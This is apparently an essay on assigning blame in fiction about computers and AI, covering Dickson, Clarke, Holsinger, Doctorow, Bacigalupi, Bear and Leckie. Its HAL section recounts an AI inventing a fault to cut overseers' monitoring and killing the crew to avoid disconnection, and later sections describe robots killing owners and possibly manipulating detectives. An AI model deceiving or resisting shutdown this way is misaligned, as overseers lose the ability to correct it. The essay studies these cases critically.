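Dickson's "Computers Don't Argue" (1965) consists of letters, notes, punch cards and official forms. Walter A. Child of Panduk, Michigan, pays a book club $4.98 for Rudyard Kipling's *Kim* and receives a copy with half its pages missing. He sends it back, and the club sends him Robert Louis Stevenson's *Kidnapped*. He returns that too, and the club then bills him for it.

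Anybody at the club who read Child's letters could have cancelled the bill. Instead, he gets more punch cards, then a form letter from Samuel Grimes, the collection manager. The club passes the debt to a collection agency, which passes it to a lawyer named Pruitt. Child, delighted to be writing to a human being at last, explains everything. Pruitt answers that he has no information about any returned book, and that the club would hardly have hired him if Child's account were true. Pruitt could have asked the club to check, but he treats being hired as evidence that Child owes the money.

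A minor claims court in Chicago enters a judgment against Child for $15.66, including costs. When its computer notifies the court in Panduk, the sum appears on the card as 1566, where the statute number should be. Joe, a clerk, notices that statutes in the 1500 series are criminal and forwards the card to his friend Harry in the criminal section. Joe's own note says that the card comes from a minor claims court, which should have made him doubt that the case was criminal. If the costs had been a dollar lower, the number would have been 1466, and he would presumably have kept the card.

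Statute 1566 concerns kidnapping. The criminal records now show that A. Walter has kidnapped a child named Robert Louis Stevenson. Child, meanwhile, has gone to Chicago to settle the matter in person. The police arrest him at the book club and report that he was trying to collect $4.98 from Grimes. This is odd behavior for a fugitive kidnapper, but the police hold him because the records list him as guilty.

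There is no transcript because there has been no trial, but the records office concludes that somebody has misfiled it. When the judge, McDivot, asks whether the victim was harmed, the national statistics office reports that Robert Louis Stevenson died at 44, and nobody asks when he died. Malagasi, the official who passes this on to the judge, vaguely recognizes the name, associates it with pirates and buried loot, and suggests that Stevenson may have been a gangster.

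Child's court-appointed lawyer, Michael Reynolds, is the first person to work out the whole story. He convinces McDivot in less than three minutes. But McDivot says that he must follow the records, which show a conviction, and that the victim's death makes a death sentence mandatory. Thompson remarks that in large organisations the people who know about a defect may lack the power to correct it, while those with the power may not know. McDivot knows the truth but says he lacks the power to act on it. He could have refused to pass sentence and accepted the consequences for his career, but he passes it and writes to the governor that it is ridiculous.

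Reynolds also makes a mistake. He has five days to file an appeal, but he doesn't bother and asks the governor for a pardon instead. The governor is in Berlin, and his secretary writes to say so only after the five days are over. The prison warden offers to help Child escape, but Child declines because he has heard that the governor is back and trusts that everything will now straighten itself out.

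The governor signs the pardon on 1 July, the day before the execution. The state's routing service returns it to him with a card because he left out his routing number. He must resubmit it with a form signed by his superior, but the office is closed until 5 July. Dickson ends the story with this card and doesn't show the execution. The holiday makes the delay fatal, but the missing number had already stopped the pardon, so ICT in Education's *Dystopian visions* is only partly right to attribute the ending to an out-of-office reply. The warden was prepared to let his prisoner escape, so a telephone call would surely have been enough to stop the execution.

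In Dickson's story, each person who handles the case accepts the previous document as proof and adds another that makes the case look stronger. Because they don't judge independently, having many checks protects less than it should. If seven people each had an even chance of catching the mistake and judged independently, it would get past all of them only once in 128 times. In *The Naked Sun*, Leebig deliberately divides a killing into steps that look harmless to the robots that carry them out, but nobody plans the division in Dickson's story.

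The computers are responsible for putting the sum in the wrong place and for repeatedly persisting in errors, but people are responsible for most of the rest. The title and Reynolds's complaint about machine-made records encourage readers to blame the computers, but Pruitt did argue, and he was wrong. He seems the most blameworthy of the named characters, because he had Child's full explanation, in plain English, before there was any judgment. Even so, he could have expected only that Child would pay a few dollars he didn't owe. The lawmakers who bound judges to computer records and shortened the time for appeals had more reason to foresee that an innocent man might die.

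Dickson tells the story in documents, so there is no narrator to point out the careless people. Readers see each paper as its recipient saw it and can understand why it looked routine. They also see all the papers together, which no character does before Reynolds, so they get the joke about *Kidnapped* long before anyone in authority does. In the private notes, Joe asks Harry how business is, and Reynolds apologises for missing a fishing trip. These people are friendly and fairly intelligent, and they would probably have helped Child if he had been standing in front of them.

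Telling the story through papers also makes the disaster easier to bring about, because ordinary conversations can happen only offstage, and one conversation might have ended the matter at almost any point. Dickson includes two, Child's visit to the club and Reynolds's meeting with the judge, and explains why each fails. It is less clear why nobody at the club or in Pruitt's office makes a phone call in six months.

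The editor's cuts in "STET" would have removed the people from the record. Dickson's "Computers Don't Argue" gives everyone's name, job and signature, but it is still difficult to say who killed Walter Child.

### What HAL had orders to hide

HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship *Discovery* in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills four of the five people aboard. It also talks, makes plans and keeps secrets, so Nissenbaum's bullet is a poor comparison for it.

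The ship is travelling to Saturn because an alien object found on the Moon has sent a signal there. The government has kept this secret. The three crew members who know are in hibernation. The two who are awake, David Bowman and Frank Poole, believe they are on an ordinary voyage of exploration. HAL knows the truth and has orders not to tell them.

HAL reports that the unit keeping the ship's antenna pointed at Earth is about to fail. Poole replaces it, and tests find nothing wrong with the old one. HAL then predicts that the new unit will fail too. Mission control suspects HAL is at fault and begins to discuss disconnecting it, but the message breaks off when the antenna loses contact with Earth. When Poole goes outside again, HAL drives his space pod into him. Bowman decides to wake the three sleeping crew members and threatens to disconnect HAL if it interferes. HAL opens the airlock doors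 and lets the air out of the ship, which kills the sleepers. Bowman reaches an emergency shelter, puts on a spacesuit and disconnects HAL.

The narrator of *2001* traces HAL's mistakes to a conflict between telling the truth and concealing it. HAL came to resent the link with Earth, because people there were monitoring its performance. The narrator thinks HAL might have coped with this, as most people cope with their neuroses, if nobody had threatened to disconnect it. HAL had never slept and did not know it could wake up again, so it thought disconnection meant death. It also had orders to complete the mission alone in an emergency.

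HAL made false reports because it had to keep a secret, and it killed because it feared being switched off. Both involve human failures. Officials ordered the secrecy, and somebody sent HAL into space without showing it that it could survive being switched off. If a technician had turned HAL off and on again once before launch, the four men might have lived.

In *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), a Soviet and American expedition reaches the abandoned *Discovery*, which is now near Jupiter, as in the film of *2001*. Dr Chandra, who trained HAL, restarts it and works out what went wrong. Heywood Floyd, an official involved in the first mission, sends his diagnosis to Washington. It runs roughly as follows:

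1. HAL's basic purpose was to process information accurately, without distorting or concealing it.
2. HAL had to know the real aim of the mission, because it might have to finish the mission alone.
3. Its orders forbade it to tell Bowman and Poole.
4. HAL could not satisfy both demands, and developed something like a psychosis, directed at the people monitoring it from Earth.
5. It tried to break the link with Earth by inventing a fault, which was itself a lie and made the conflict worse.
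6. It then decided to get rid of the crew.

The last step, which Floyd admits is a guess, is the weakest. An order to keep a secret doesn't require anyone's death. HAL could have asked Earth for permission to tell the truth, or told Bowman there were things it couldn't discuss. A bank clerk whose manager orders him to hide losses from auditors is in a similar position, but nobody would excuse him for killing them.

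The contradictory orders could explain why HAL would kill Bowman and Poole, since it could obey both orders once it had nobody to deceive. They don't explain why it killed the other three, who already knew the secret. The earlier novel's explanation, that HAL was afraid of disconnection, fits those deaths better, because Bowman was about to wake people who could help him. Chandra's diagnosis gives this fear less weight than the orders. He is protective of HAL, as Floyd complains, and a conflict that other people imposed is a better excuse than a wish to survive.

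The diagnosis does give good grounds for blaming the planners. Chandra says that advanced computers that pursue goals on their own get caught in this kind of loop fairly often. The planners may not have foreseen four deaths, but by Thompson's standard they needed only to expect trouble of that general kind, and an expert could have told them about it. Floyd adds that he had objected to the policy in writing. He doesn't say why, so he may have been concerned about the crew's ignorance rather than the computer's health.

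Floyd does much more to excuse HAL than to blame the planners. He says that the President ordered the secrecy about the alien object. But he doesn't say who decided not to tell Bowman and Poole, or who gave HAL its instructions, and his own objections were overruled "at a higher level". Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for a similar omission. It examined the government's failures in great detail but declined to judge individuals, and one of its chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have blown the commission apart. That may have been true, but Thompson objects that officials who read such a report learn too little about what they should do differently.

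Floyd's report to the head of the space agency is also secret. The relatives of the dead men can't read it, so only the government that gave the orders can hold anyone to account. Floyd and an engineer named Curnow also hide a remote-controlled cutter on HAL's power cable without telling Chandra. This is a sensible precaution with a computer that has killed four people, but secrecy caused those deaths, and they are now keeping another secret on the same ship.

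The diagnosis implies that much of the blame belongs to the people who ordered the concealment, but readers have to draw that conclusion themselves. Within the novel it mainly excuses HAL, which gets its job back and does it well, while nobody in Washington has to explain anything in response to Floyd's report.

### Who could name the person at fault

In Asimov's story, the three men confess, so the reader can name them and knows exactly what each did. Only the officials who falsified the original figures remain anonymous. In Dickson's story, the reader can name nearly everyone who handled Child's case and could reasonably blame Pruitt most, but would struggle to find one person whose fault is anywhere near as large as the harm. In Clarke's, the reader knows who killed the crew and what order came before the killings, but can trace that order only to an office.

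The characters know much less than the reader. Child goes to prison without learning about the card that put him there, and Bowman has to disconnect HAL before he finds out why the ship was sent. In Asimov's story the whole planet is ignorant, which seems harmless because Earth won. Asimov doesn't mention the soldiers who fought in the attacks that Swift chose by tossing a coin. Some of them presumably died, and their families still believe that the attacks were based on Multivac's calculations.

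## Sharing the blame for a car crash

Multivac gets the credit for winning a war, but when a real machine kills somebody, people often blame the person nearest to it. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the car's systems and take over in an emergency. Footage from inside the car showed the driver looking down at her lap until just before the impact. The police chief soon told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

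Two months later, federal investigators reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that it ran with the Volvo's own automatic braking disabled. With that braking on, the Volvo would probably have stopped in time.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) discusses this crash as a likely example of a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator, who takes the blame for a system he or she barely controlled. Elish compares the operator to the part of a car that buckles in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

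Elish explains how this happens with an example from aviation. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. But people pay less attention when a machine does the work, and their skills fade, so they are bad at taking over suddenly. The safety driver in Tempe may well deserve some blame for looking away, but so do the people who designed a job that required doing nothing for hours and then reacting at once.

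Operators don't always take the blame. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Its overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. A driver is more likely to be blamed after a sudden, well-publicised crash.

### The boy at the wheel

According to SuperSummary's study guide to Bruce Holsinger's novel *Culpability* (2025), the Cassidy-Shaw family is on the way to a lacrosse tournament in a self-driving SensTrek minivan. Charlie, who is seventeen, sits at the wheel to monitor the system. His father, Noah, the narrator, is beside him, writing a legal memo on a laptop. His mother, Lorelei, a famous expert on the ethics of AI, is working in the back with his sisters, Alice, thirteen, and Izzy, ten. Alice screams, Charlie jerks the wheel, and the van hits an oncoming car. The family survives,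 but the couple in the other car, Phil and Judith Drummond, die.

At first Noah is sure the other driver was at fault, because Charlie says the car was swerving over the centre line. Then a detective, Lacey Morrissey, points out that the van also holds evidence, because it records its speed, its surroundings and movements in the cabin. A month later, on holiday, Alice tells her parents that she saw Charlie texting. She had noticed the Drummonds' car drifting towards the line and yelled to make him look up. Izzy then confesses that he was texting her. Noah had secretly bought her the phone, two years before the family's rule allowed it.

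The van's data confirm that Charlie was texting and that the Drummonds' car was inching towards the centre line. Morrissey still blames Charlie. She argues that he wouldn't have grabbed the wheel like that if he had been watching the road, and she notes that he lied to the police twice.

Her argument about the wheel is good. If both cars were doing 60 miles an hour, the gap between them was shrinking by 176 feet a second, so a driver who spent two seconds reading a message would look up to find the other car 352 feet closer. A driver who had watched the Drummonds' car drift could have judged whether the van was already responding, but Charlie had only a scream to go on.

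But Morrissey can't arrest him, because the district attorney finds the van's system at fault. IntelliGen, which owns SensTrek, accepts full responsibility and settles with the Drummonds' family. The finding is surprising, since Noah believes that Charlie's grab switched the system off. Lorelei defends it best, arguing that SensTrek advertises the van as a safe place to be distracted, so the company should have expected a distracted person to panic and seize the wheel.

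SensTrek could have made the van ignore a sudden jerk, but then it would also ignore a driver who had seen something its sensors had missed. Airbus faced the same choice. Elish describes how Airbus's normal flight mode lets the computer overrule the pilot, while a backup mode gives the pilot control when sensors fail. Somebody will eventually die under either rule, and someone chose the van's rule long before Charlie picked up his phone.

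Alice has been confiding in a chatbot called Blair, and near the end of the book she jokes to it that she feels safe in the family's new van because Charlie isn't driving. Blair reminds her that she screamed and caused the crash, although it had told her not to. It then displays messages from before the crash, in which she complained about Charlie's texting but refused to tell her parents.

Blair is too hard on Alice. Most passengers would scream at a distracted driver if a car were drifting towards them, and they would be right to. Alice did keep quiet about the texting, but that is a small fault in a thirteen-year-old when there were two adults in the van, either of whom could have looked up. Blair's designers made it save messages about possible crimes, but apparently didn't make it alert anyone who could prevent them.

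### What Lorelei couldn't tell her family

Between the chapters, Holsinger prints extracts from Lorelei's book, *Silicon Souls*. In an early extract, Lorelei discusses the trolley problem and argues that engineers who build such choices into a heavy vehicle share responsibility for what it does. She writes that even the ethicist "cannot escape the prison-house of culpability". A favourable review, Chapter 16's *A Prison House of Blame*, takes its title from this line.

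This sounds like a professor's general remark until Lorelei tells Noah that the van was running her own algorithm. She had kept this from him because of a confidentiality agreement with Daniel Monet, the billionaire whose group owns IntelliGen. In another extract she writes that "it is we who are responsible" for the freedom people give their machines. That may be true, but "we" also lets her avoid mentioning her own role, which the agreement bars her from disclosing.

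Lorelei still trusts her algorithm. She says that more than forty thousand Americans die on the roads each year and that preventable human error causes ninety per cent of the accidents. If the same share applies to deaths, that makes 36,000 a year. Preventing a third of them would save 240,000 lives in twenty years, so her hope of saving hundreds of thousands is reasonable. But Elish points out that "human error" usually means the operator's error and leaves out the designer's, so the ninety per cent figure may partly reflect whom investigators are used to blaming.

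The drone subplot makes Lorelei's position worse. While on holiday she shows Noah an article about an American strike in Yemen that hit two buses full of civilians. In the transcript of a confidential hearing, a major tells a senator that a swarm of autonomous drones was heading for a suspected missile depot when it reprocessed its data and attacked the buses instead. He says the swarms had previously cut civilian casualties by seventy per cent and now learn by themselves, like his children once they have left home. Sparrow used nearly the same comparison to excuse programmers, but it doesn't explain why the swarm chose the buses.

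Lorelei eventually admits to Noah that Monet passed her algorithm to the army for its autonomous weapons. She had been too absorbed in her work to question his team. Monet, who chose to use the algorithm this way, deserves more of the blame than she does. But she also co-wrote a top-secret paper on an algorithm suitable for cars, boats and drones, so she had a reason to ask who wanted the drones. Unlike Kyra in "In the Loop", who knew what her software was for, Lorelei can plead ignorance, but she could have found out by asking a few questions.

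By the time she tells him this, the Pentagon is trying to recruit her to develop software for a swarm of defensive drones on land, at sea and in the air. She is tempted because she thinks somebody has to make these machines behave. Noah persuades her to write about AI for ordinary readers instead. That may inform the public, but the existing drones still use her work.

### A guilty family before there was an AI

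Holsinger doesn't want readers to pick one culprit. He told Pollok (2026), in *Desperate Efficiency*, that culpability is "a collective mode of responsibility that touches all of us", and gave climate change as another example. He also said that the first draft contained no AI. In a May 2026 talk, reported in The California Tech's *AI, Ethics, and the Art of Culpability*, he called that draft "very analog". It was already about a family in a car accident for which everyone in the car was partly responsible. After a ride in a driverless Waymo taxi shook him, he changed the story so that software was driving.

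Holsinger started with a family who all felt guilty, and added the self-driving car and its manufacturer later. This matters to anyone who wants to treat the novel as evidence about machines, because he did not get the idea of shared blame from the car's failures.

At the same talk he connected the title with *felix culpa*, the medieval idea that original sin was a fortunate fault because it led to redemption. He likes how widely this spreads guilt. But blameworthiness requires some knowledge and control, and people are said to inherit original sin without having done anything. A feeling of guilt that everybody shares may be healthy, but it can't determine who deserves blame for the Drummonds' deaths.

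Critics disagree about how deeply the novel *Culpability* explores the question of blame. Ron Charles, in The Washington Post's *Oprah’s Book Club pick ‘Culpability’ taps into our AI anxiety* (2025), compares it to the moral fiction of the nineteenth century and praises how Holsinger explores "distributed culpability". A reviewer for Ethics Unwrapped, a blog at the University of Texas, recommends the book to beginners but thinks the question of blame recedes "perhaps too far into the background". The reviewer does credit Holsinger with gradually supplying enough evidence for a lawyer to accuse every family member, as well as the car's designers, manufacturer and sellers.

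The Washington Independent Review of Books' *Culpability* describes the novel as family fiction that is still good to argue about. Tapper, in *Dead Ahead*, also thinks it is a family story at its core. In a review also titled *Culpability*, the blogger jeverett15 (2026), the harshest of these readers, finds most of the characters thin and accuses Holsinger of playing a shell game with their secrets, but admits that some of the revelations are thought-provoking.

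The family drama bears on the question of blame, because Noah can't tell who caused the crash until his children and his wife admit what they were doing. But his narration tilts the blame toward the family. He describes his own faults and theirs at close range, and meets the people who build such systems mainly at Monet's dinner party, where he gets drunk and can't follow the jargon. He hardly knows the Drummonds. He catches himself feeling relieved that they were old, and is ashamed of weighing their lives by age.

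### Whether the manufacturer gets away with it

If everybody is culpable, IntelliGen may owe less money, but it is no less blameworthy. Suppose a court awards the Drummonds' son $10 million. If the judge assigns 30 per cent of the liability to the family, IntelliGen pays $7 million instead of the full amount. But Charlie's texting doesn't improve the van's design or make its advertising more honest, and Noah can deserve blame for using his laptop without reducing the engineers' blame.

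So the collective view doesn't logically excuse the manufacturer. It becomes a problem when people stop there and treat all the faults as equal, which they aren't:

- IntelliGen had the most control, since it decided how the van would hand over, and a subsidiary told customers they could relax.
- Lorelei did little wrong as a passenger. As the designer of the algorithm, she was better placed than anyone else in the van to know its limits.
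- Charlie knew he was supposed to be watching and chose to text. The grab itself was a reflex.
- Noah was the adult in the front seat. He didn't know about the texting, but he could have found out by turning his head.
- Alice gave a reasonable warning after keeping quiet for too long.
- Izzy sent messages to a brother she adored, and at ten could hardly have been expected to stop him reading them.

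In the novel, IntelliGen pays a settlement that Lorelei and her sister Julia, the dean of a law school, help to arrange. The company accepts liability without much accountability, because it avoids explaining itself and no court examines how the van was meant to return control to a frightened teenager. Within weeks, the Cassidy-Shaws have bought another SensTrek.

Lorelei and Charlie do better than the company in this respect. They visit the Drummonds' family to explain their own parts in the crash, though they let the new van drive them there. Ethics Unwrapped suggests that "Accountability" would have been just as good a title, given the surprise ending.

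Morrissey fears the opposite of what Elish describes. She tells Noah that his son is getting away with manslaughter because lawyers can blame the autodrive. The Tempe police chief was quick to blame the person, while the novel's district attorney blames the machine, although both drivers were looking down when they should have been watching. One good reason to be gentler with Charlie is that SensTrek had invited him to relax, while Uber's driver was there to pay attention. But Charlie also has a lawyer on a $10,000 retainer and a mother who can speak to the manufacturer's owner in person. Anna, in "STET", had no such access to Toyota. Whether a driver becomes a crumple zone may depend partly on money and connections.

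### Who may change the software

Unlike Charlie, who could at least grab the wheel, most of the passengers in Cory Doctorow's *Car Wars* (2017), which Deakin University first published in 2016, have no way to stop their cars. In Craphound's *Free audiobook of Car Wars, my self-driving car/crypto back-door apocalypse story* (2016), a post on his website, Doctorow says he wanted to get beyond the "trite and largely irrelevant trolley problem".

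In the story, governments have drawn up secret lists of whom cars should save. Three children in the car outrank four in the street, for example. But a car's sensors can't determine for certain whether it is about to hit pedestrians, a school bus or a lorry full of dynamite. Only the software teams ask the more practical question of what stops owners from reprogramming a car that will sometimes sacrifice them. The makers respond by locking owners out of the software. The police like this because it lets them control the cars instead.

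In Damascus, the government uses its access to drive cars at protesters, while the passengers pound on the emergency brakes. In Melbourne, nearly half the cars suddenly form a convoy and race out of the city. Samuel, an engineer at Huawei, works out how somebody made this happen without breaking into any of them:

1. People with hidden faces stepped in front of cars, which set off the software for possible suicides and then the software for pranks.
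2. The cars alerted the police and began making way for emergency vehicles.
3. Running short of computing power, they bunched into a tight formation, which blocked the road behind them.
4. The emergency vehicles couldn't get past, so the messages to clear the road became more urgent.
5. The cars found by trial and error that driving faster satisfied the messages, and they sped up until a tyre burst.

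Hundreds of vehicles crash. Samuel feels vindicated, having shouted at officials and bosses for years that nobody could build a back door that only the good side could use.

Damascus supports his argument better than Melbourne does. In Melbourne, nobody had stolen the police's keys. The attackers exploited rules about pedestrians and emergency vehicles, and any driverless car would need some version of those. The result was so deadly because passengers couldn't tell their cars to pull over. One passenger, nineteen-year-old Yan, posts appeals for help from inside his car and survives because its battery runs out.

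The attackers bear most of the blame for Melbourne, followed by the officials who overruled the engineers. Samuel is also partly to blame, because he knew more than the officials did and still added their contractors' code to Huawei's cars without being allowed to inspect it. Doctorow's narrator remarks drily that engineers at other companies had shouted just enough "to satisfy their honor" before giving in.

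Doctorow's alternative is Baylea, a student in Burbank, California, who runs illegal software on a car she has rebuilt. When every other car in the school's lot drives itself away to join another deadly convoy, hers stays and takes her home, keeping well clear of pedestrians. But she is an unusually careful hacker. Her school bans such software because it says the software endangers other people, and Doctorow makes the school's letter pompous without refuting it. An owner who programs a car never to sacrifice him makes it more dangerous for everyone outside. Like Baylea, Yan and his mother decide never to ride in a car without changing its software first, which is sensible for them but doesn't resolve the risk to pedestrians.

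### A death the car chose

In Dave Hangman's *The Black Widow Case*, a short story published in *Philosophy Now* in 2024, a self-driving car sacrifices its passenger, Mr Portman. A family of five runs a red light in front of the car, which can't brake in time, so it swerves down an embankment and lands on a parked vehicle, which explodes. Portman dies, and when his widow claims on their accident insurance, an agent tells her the company won't pay.

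The agent argues that an accident is unplanned and unintentional. The car chose to risk Portman's life to save the family, so his death resulted from a voluntary decision and was no more an accident than if he had used the car to kill himself.

The comparison with suicide weakens the argument, because the policy covered Portman's life and he didn't choose to die. If a human chauffeur had swerved to avoid three children and killed his passenger, most people would call it an accident, even though he turned the wheel on purpose. The agent also changes his mind about who decided. When Mrs Portman asks who gave a software company power over her husband's life, he replies that the programmers made the choice by building in their own values. But they had chosen a general rule, and none of them knew of Portman or the parked vehicle.

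He suggests that she sue the software company, but warns her that she can't win against both, because she would have to call the death programmed in one court and accidental in the other. Mrs Portman sues them both and wins. Her claims are less contradictory than he thinks. A death caused by badly designed brakes is an accident, and the manufacturer may still be liable for it. She argues in both cases that the design denied her husband any say in saving himself.

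Nobody in the story sues the driver who ran the red light, the only person who plainly did something wrong that day. Mrs Portman calls the driver's error the root of the matter, but the agent replies that the car's change of route caused the death, and neither mentions the driver again.

The judge also orders the software company to let each customer fill in an ethical questionnaire, which the car will follow in an emergency. This gives owners the control Doctorow wants for them, but over the question he considers irrelevant. The people in the other car have no say in Portman's answers, and they might have died if he had put himself first. The order also helps the company's lawyers, who can point to the owner's answers the next time a car sacrifices its owner to save strangers.

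## The machine as the accused

In "The Black Widow Case", Mrs Portman sues two companies over her husband's death, but nobody considers charging the car. It followed a rule its programmers had written, and nothing suggests that it knew what a death was. Other writers have invented machines that are harder to rule out as defendants, because they can talk about what they did, and some want to.

### What blame requires of a machine

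Suppose a nursing robot gives a patient a fatal dose of morphine. Before blaming it, an investigator would need to know whether it understood that it was ending the life of somebody who wanted to live. The word "lethal" in its log wouldn't be enough to show this, since a chess program can record the loss of its queen without understanding that anything bad has happened. The investigator would also need to know whether the robot was in control of its arm or a hacker had taken it over.

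Blame also seems to require that the robot could have acted differently, and it is hard to see how a machine could. If investigators ran the same program a thousand times with the same inputs, it would probably give the fatal dose every time. But a human brain might be just as predictable to somebody who knew enough about it, and courts don't acquit everyone for that reason.

A more useful test is whether the robot would have acted differently if the facts had been different. If it would have stopped had the patient begged, it was able to respond to a reason not to kill. Philosophers call this ability reasons-responsiveness, and a deterministic machine can have it. A robot that would have stopped for a watching supervisor but not for a begging patient looks guiltier still, because it could hold back and apparently didn't think the patient was worth holding back for.

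Punishment requires more than blame does. A prison sentence may deter other people, prevent a repeat, reform the criminal or give him what he deserves. Resetting the nursing robot to its factory settings would prevent a repeat, just as throwing away a faulty kettle would, but it would punish the robot only if the robot minded. HAL would have minded, because he took disconnection for death. A complete reset also couldn't reform the robot, because nobody would be left to regret the crime.

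### The robot with a head in her bag

In Paolo Bacigalupi's short story "Mika Model" (2016), a sex robot comes to a police station and tells Detective Rivera that she needs a lawyer. He recognises her from advertisements as a Mika, a model worth fifty thousand dollars. She takes a man's severed head out of a Nordstrom bag, puts a carving knife beside it, giggles, and says she thinks she needs to be punished. *"Mika Model" by Paolo Bacigalupi* (Aaron, 2016) quotes the passage in which Rivera notices that she says this exactly as she does in the advertisements, so he can't tell her confession from a sales pitch.

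The head belongs to Mika's owner. In dialogue reprinted by Boing Boing (2016), Mika tells Rivera that she "did something real" because her owner had hurt her and said the pain wasn't real, since nothing in her was real.

Rivera has to decide whether he is dealing with a murder or a defective product. In *When a Robot Kills, Is It Murder or Product Liability?*, a response to the story, the law professor Calo (2016) explains what each would involve. A murder charge requires mens rea, a guilty mind, which here means that Mika intended the killing. Mika argues that people are only soft machines, who also start with built-in protocols and add to them through experience.

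Her argument shows at most that being a machine doesn't rule out intent. It doesn't show that she had any, since some machines, such as kettles, have none. Her stated motive is better evidence of intent, because she names a wrong, the man who did it and what she wanted to prove to him. She presumably wouldn't have killed an owner who was kind to her, so she seems to pass the test of changed facts.

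Mika's job is to work out what each customer wants and supply it. She says of her owner, "He wanted me to be real. So I was real to him." Taken literally, this means she killed him as part of giving him what he wanted. A machine that had learned to satisfy a man who wanted a real victim might retaliate as a real victim would, but without any resentment.

The claim against the manufacturer, Executive Pleasures, is no simpler. If Mika was defective, the company could face strict liability, which means paying for the harm even if nobody was careless. The company could argue that the owner misused her by torturing her, and that it couldn't have foreseen a beheading. Customers had died before, but only from what the company called "stamina issues". Calo suspects that Executive Pleasures might escape liability this time but lose if it happened again.

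Another Mika might soon kill her owner, because the Mikas share their data in nightly updates. If this one learned from her owner's cruelty that killing him was the answer, others could have learned it by morning. Imprisoning one robot would not protect the other customers, who need a recall. The updates also make it harder to say whom to charge. If the motive was built up from data on thousands of owners and spread across the whole product line, the Mika at Rivera's desk may be only the one that happened to act on it.

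Before Rivera can decide, the company's lawyer, Holly Simms, arrives, mocks him for being so easily manipulated, and destroys Mika's processor with a screwdriver. "It's better if you don't anthropomorphize," she tells him. According to ABA Journal's *Law prof ponders*, she also assures him that the company's contracts and policies cover every contingency.

A contract can settle who pays for the owner's death, but not whether Mika was a person, and Mika never signed one. Simms is in the wrong either way. If Mika was a person, Simms has just killed her in front of a policeman. If Mika was a product, as Simms claims, she was the most important evidence in a violent death, and Rivera should have guarded her more carefully for that reason. Instead, the company that might have to pay for the death has wrecked her.

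### A murder charge as a rescue

Elizabeth Bear's "Dolly" (2011) also begins with a dead owner, but the detectives have longer to think. Somebody has disembowelled the billionaire Clive Steele in his locked house, and the only other occupant is his companion robot, Dolly, who is covered in blood. The story's opening lines, available on Apex Magazine's site, describe how Dolly "awakened" with olive skin and dark hair on Sunday and as a pale redhead on Tuesday. Her owner can evidently change her body as he likes. But the word "awakened" hints, before any detective arrives, that Dolly is more than a thing.

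Rosamund (Roz) Kirkbride investigates with Peter King, an expert in software forensics who doesn't believe that Dolly is sentient. His view is also the legal one. Lord explains in *Asimov's — January 2011* that robots are supposed to be non-sentient, and the law doesn't apply to non-sentient machines. The detectives consider whether somebody hacked Dolly and planted a Trojan, a hidden program that made her kill Steele and then erased itself. If so, she was a murder weapon, and they should be looking for whoever used her.

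The choice of category determines nearly everything that follows, in both stories:

| If the robot is | Who answers for the death | What the owner's cruelty does | What happens to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon | Whoever tampered with her | Perhaps gives that person a motive | Police examine her, then somebody resets her |
| A faulty product | The manufacturer | Helps the manufacturer, as misuse | The company repairs, resets or destroys her |
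| A suspect | The robot | Helps the robot, as a defence | She gets a lawyer and a trial |

The cruelty is the same in every row, but Mika's bruises support the company's case if she is a product and her own if she is a suspect. A manufacturer therefore has two reasons to insist that its robots are things.

Roz and Peter gradually change their minds about Dolly. Hart, in *Stories in Isaac Asimov's Science Fiction, January 2011 issue*, picks out the clues. Dolly listens to experimental jazz because she enjoys it, and she dodges a question in a way detectives learn to notice. The jazz is weak evidence, since a companion might have acquired odd tastes to please a well-read owner. The evasion is stronger evidence because it suggests she knows an answer could hurt her, though the makers of an expensive sex robot would surely have taught it to be discreet.

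If the police treat Dolly as a machine, somebody will wipe her. If they charge her with murder, she can argue that she killed a man who had been abusing her, or bargain for a lesser sentence. She prefers to face the charge. This is an unusual detective story because being accused is the only thing that can save the suspect.

Hart considers Dolly's choice the final proof that she is sentient, but it falls short of proof, because any program that predicted a reset and aimed to avoid one would choose the same way. He also wonders whether Dolly has manipulated the detectives into taking her side. She may have, but a human defendant who puts on a suit and looks sorry is doing something similar, and nobody concludes that he has no mind. Roz has enough doubt to justify a hearing, which is all she needs at this stage.

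Bear ends the story before any trial. Charging the machine would certainly be risky. Calo argues that a machine that can be responsible for wrongdoing, rather than merely cause it, is also a candidate for rights. People say that engineers designed a driverless car to keep its passengers safe, not that the car has a responsibility to them. So anyone who seriously accuses Mika of murder has partly accepted that she should be allowed a lawyer.

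Consistency does seem to require that, but courts have not always been consistent. In 1855 Missouri tried an enslaved woman named Celia for killing the owner who had repeatedly raped her. State law let women use force to resist rape, but the judge refused to let the jury apply it to her, and the state hanged her. The court held Celia responsible as a person but treated her as property when she needed a defence. Dolly's lawyer would have to keep the court from doing the same to her.

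### A ship that shot its lieutenant

In Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice* (2013), a ship's mind kills an officer it loves because somebody orders it to, whereas Mika and Dolly kill men who mistreated them. The ship, the *Justice of Toren*, is a troop carrier belonging to an empire called the Radch. Its mind also runs many ancillaries, the bodies of conquered people whose own minds the empire destroyed. The narrator, Breq, is one of these bodies and all that remains of the ship.

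The empire's ruler, Anaander Mianaai, also lives in many bodies, which have secretly begun to fight each other. In an occupied city, Mianaai orders Lieutenant Awn to have civilians killed in a temple. Awn gives the order and the ship's ancillaries shoot them. Later, aboard the ship, Mianaai demands further loyalty from Awn, who refuses and says she should have refused in the temple. Mianaai tells the ship to shoot Awn. It does, then turns its gun on Mianaai. The ship is lost soon afterwards, but Breq escapes and spends almost twenty years looking for a weapon that can kill the ruler.

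Soldiers can't usually excuse an atrocity by saying that they had orders. Under the principles that the United Nations drew from the Nuremberg trials, a soldier is responsible if "a moral choice was in fact possible to him". It is hard to say whether one was possible for the ship. Moments after killing Awn on the command of the highest authority it knew, the ship fired on that authority, so by then it could disobey. But killing Awn may have been what broke its obedience, in which case firing afterwards doesn't show that it could have refused the order to kill her.

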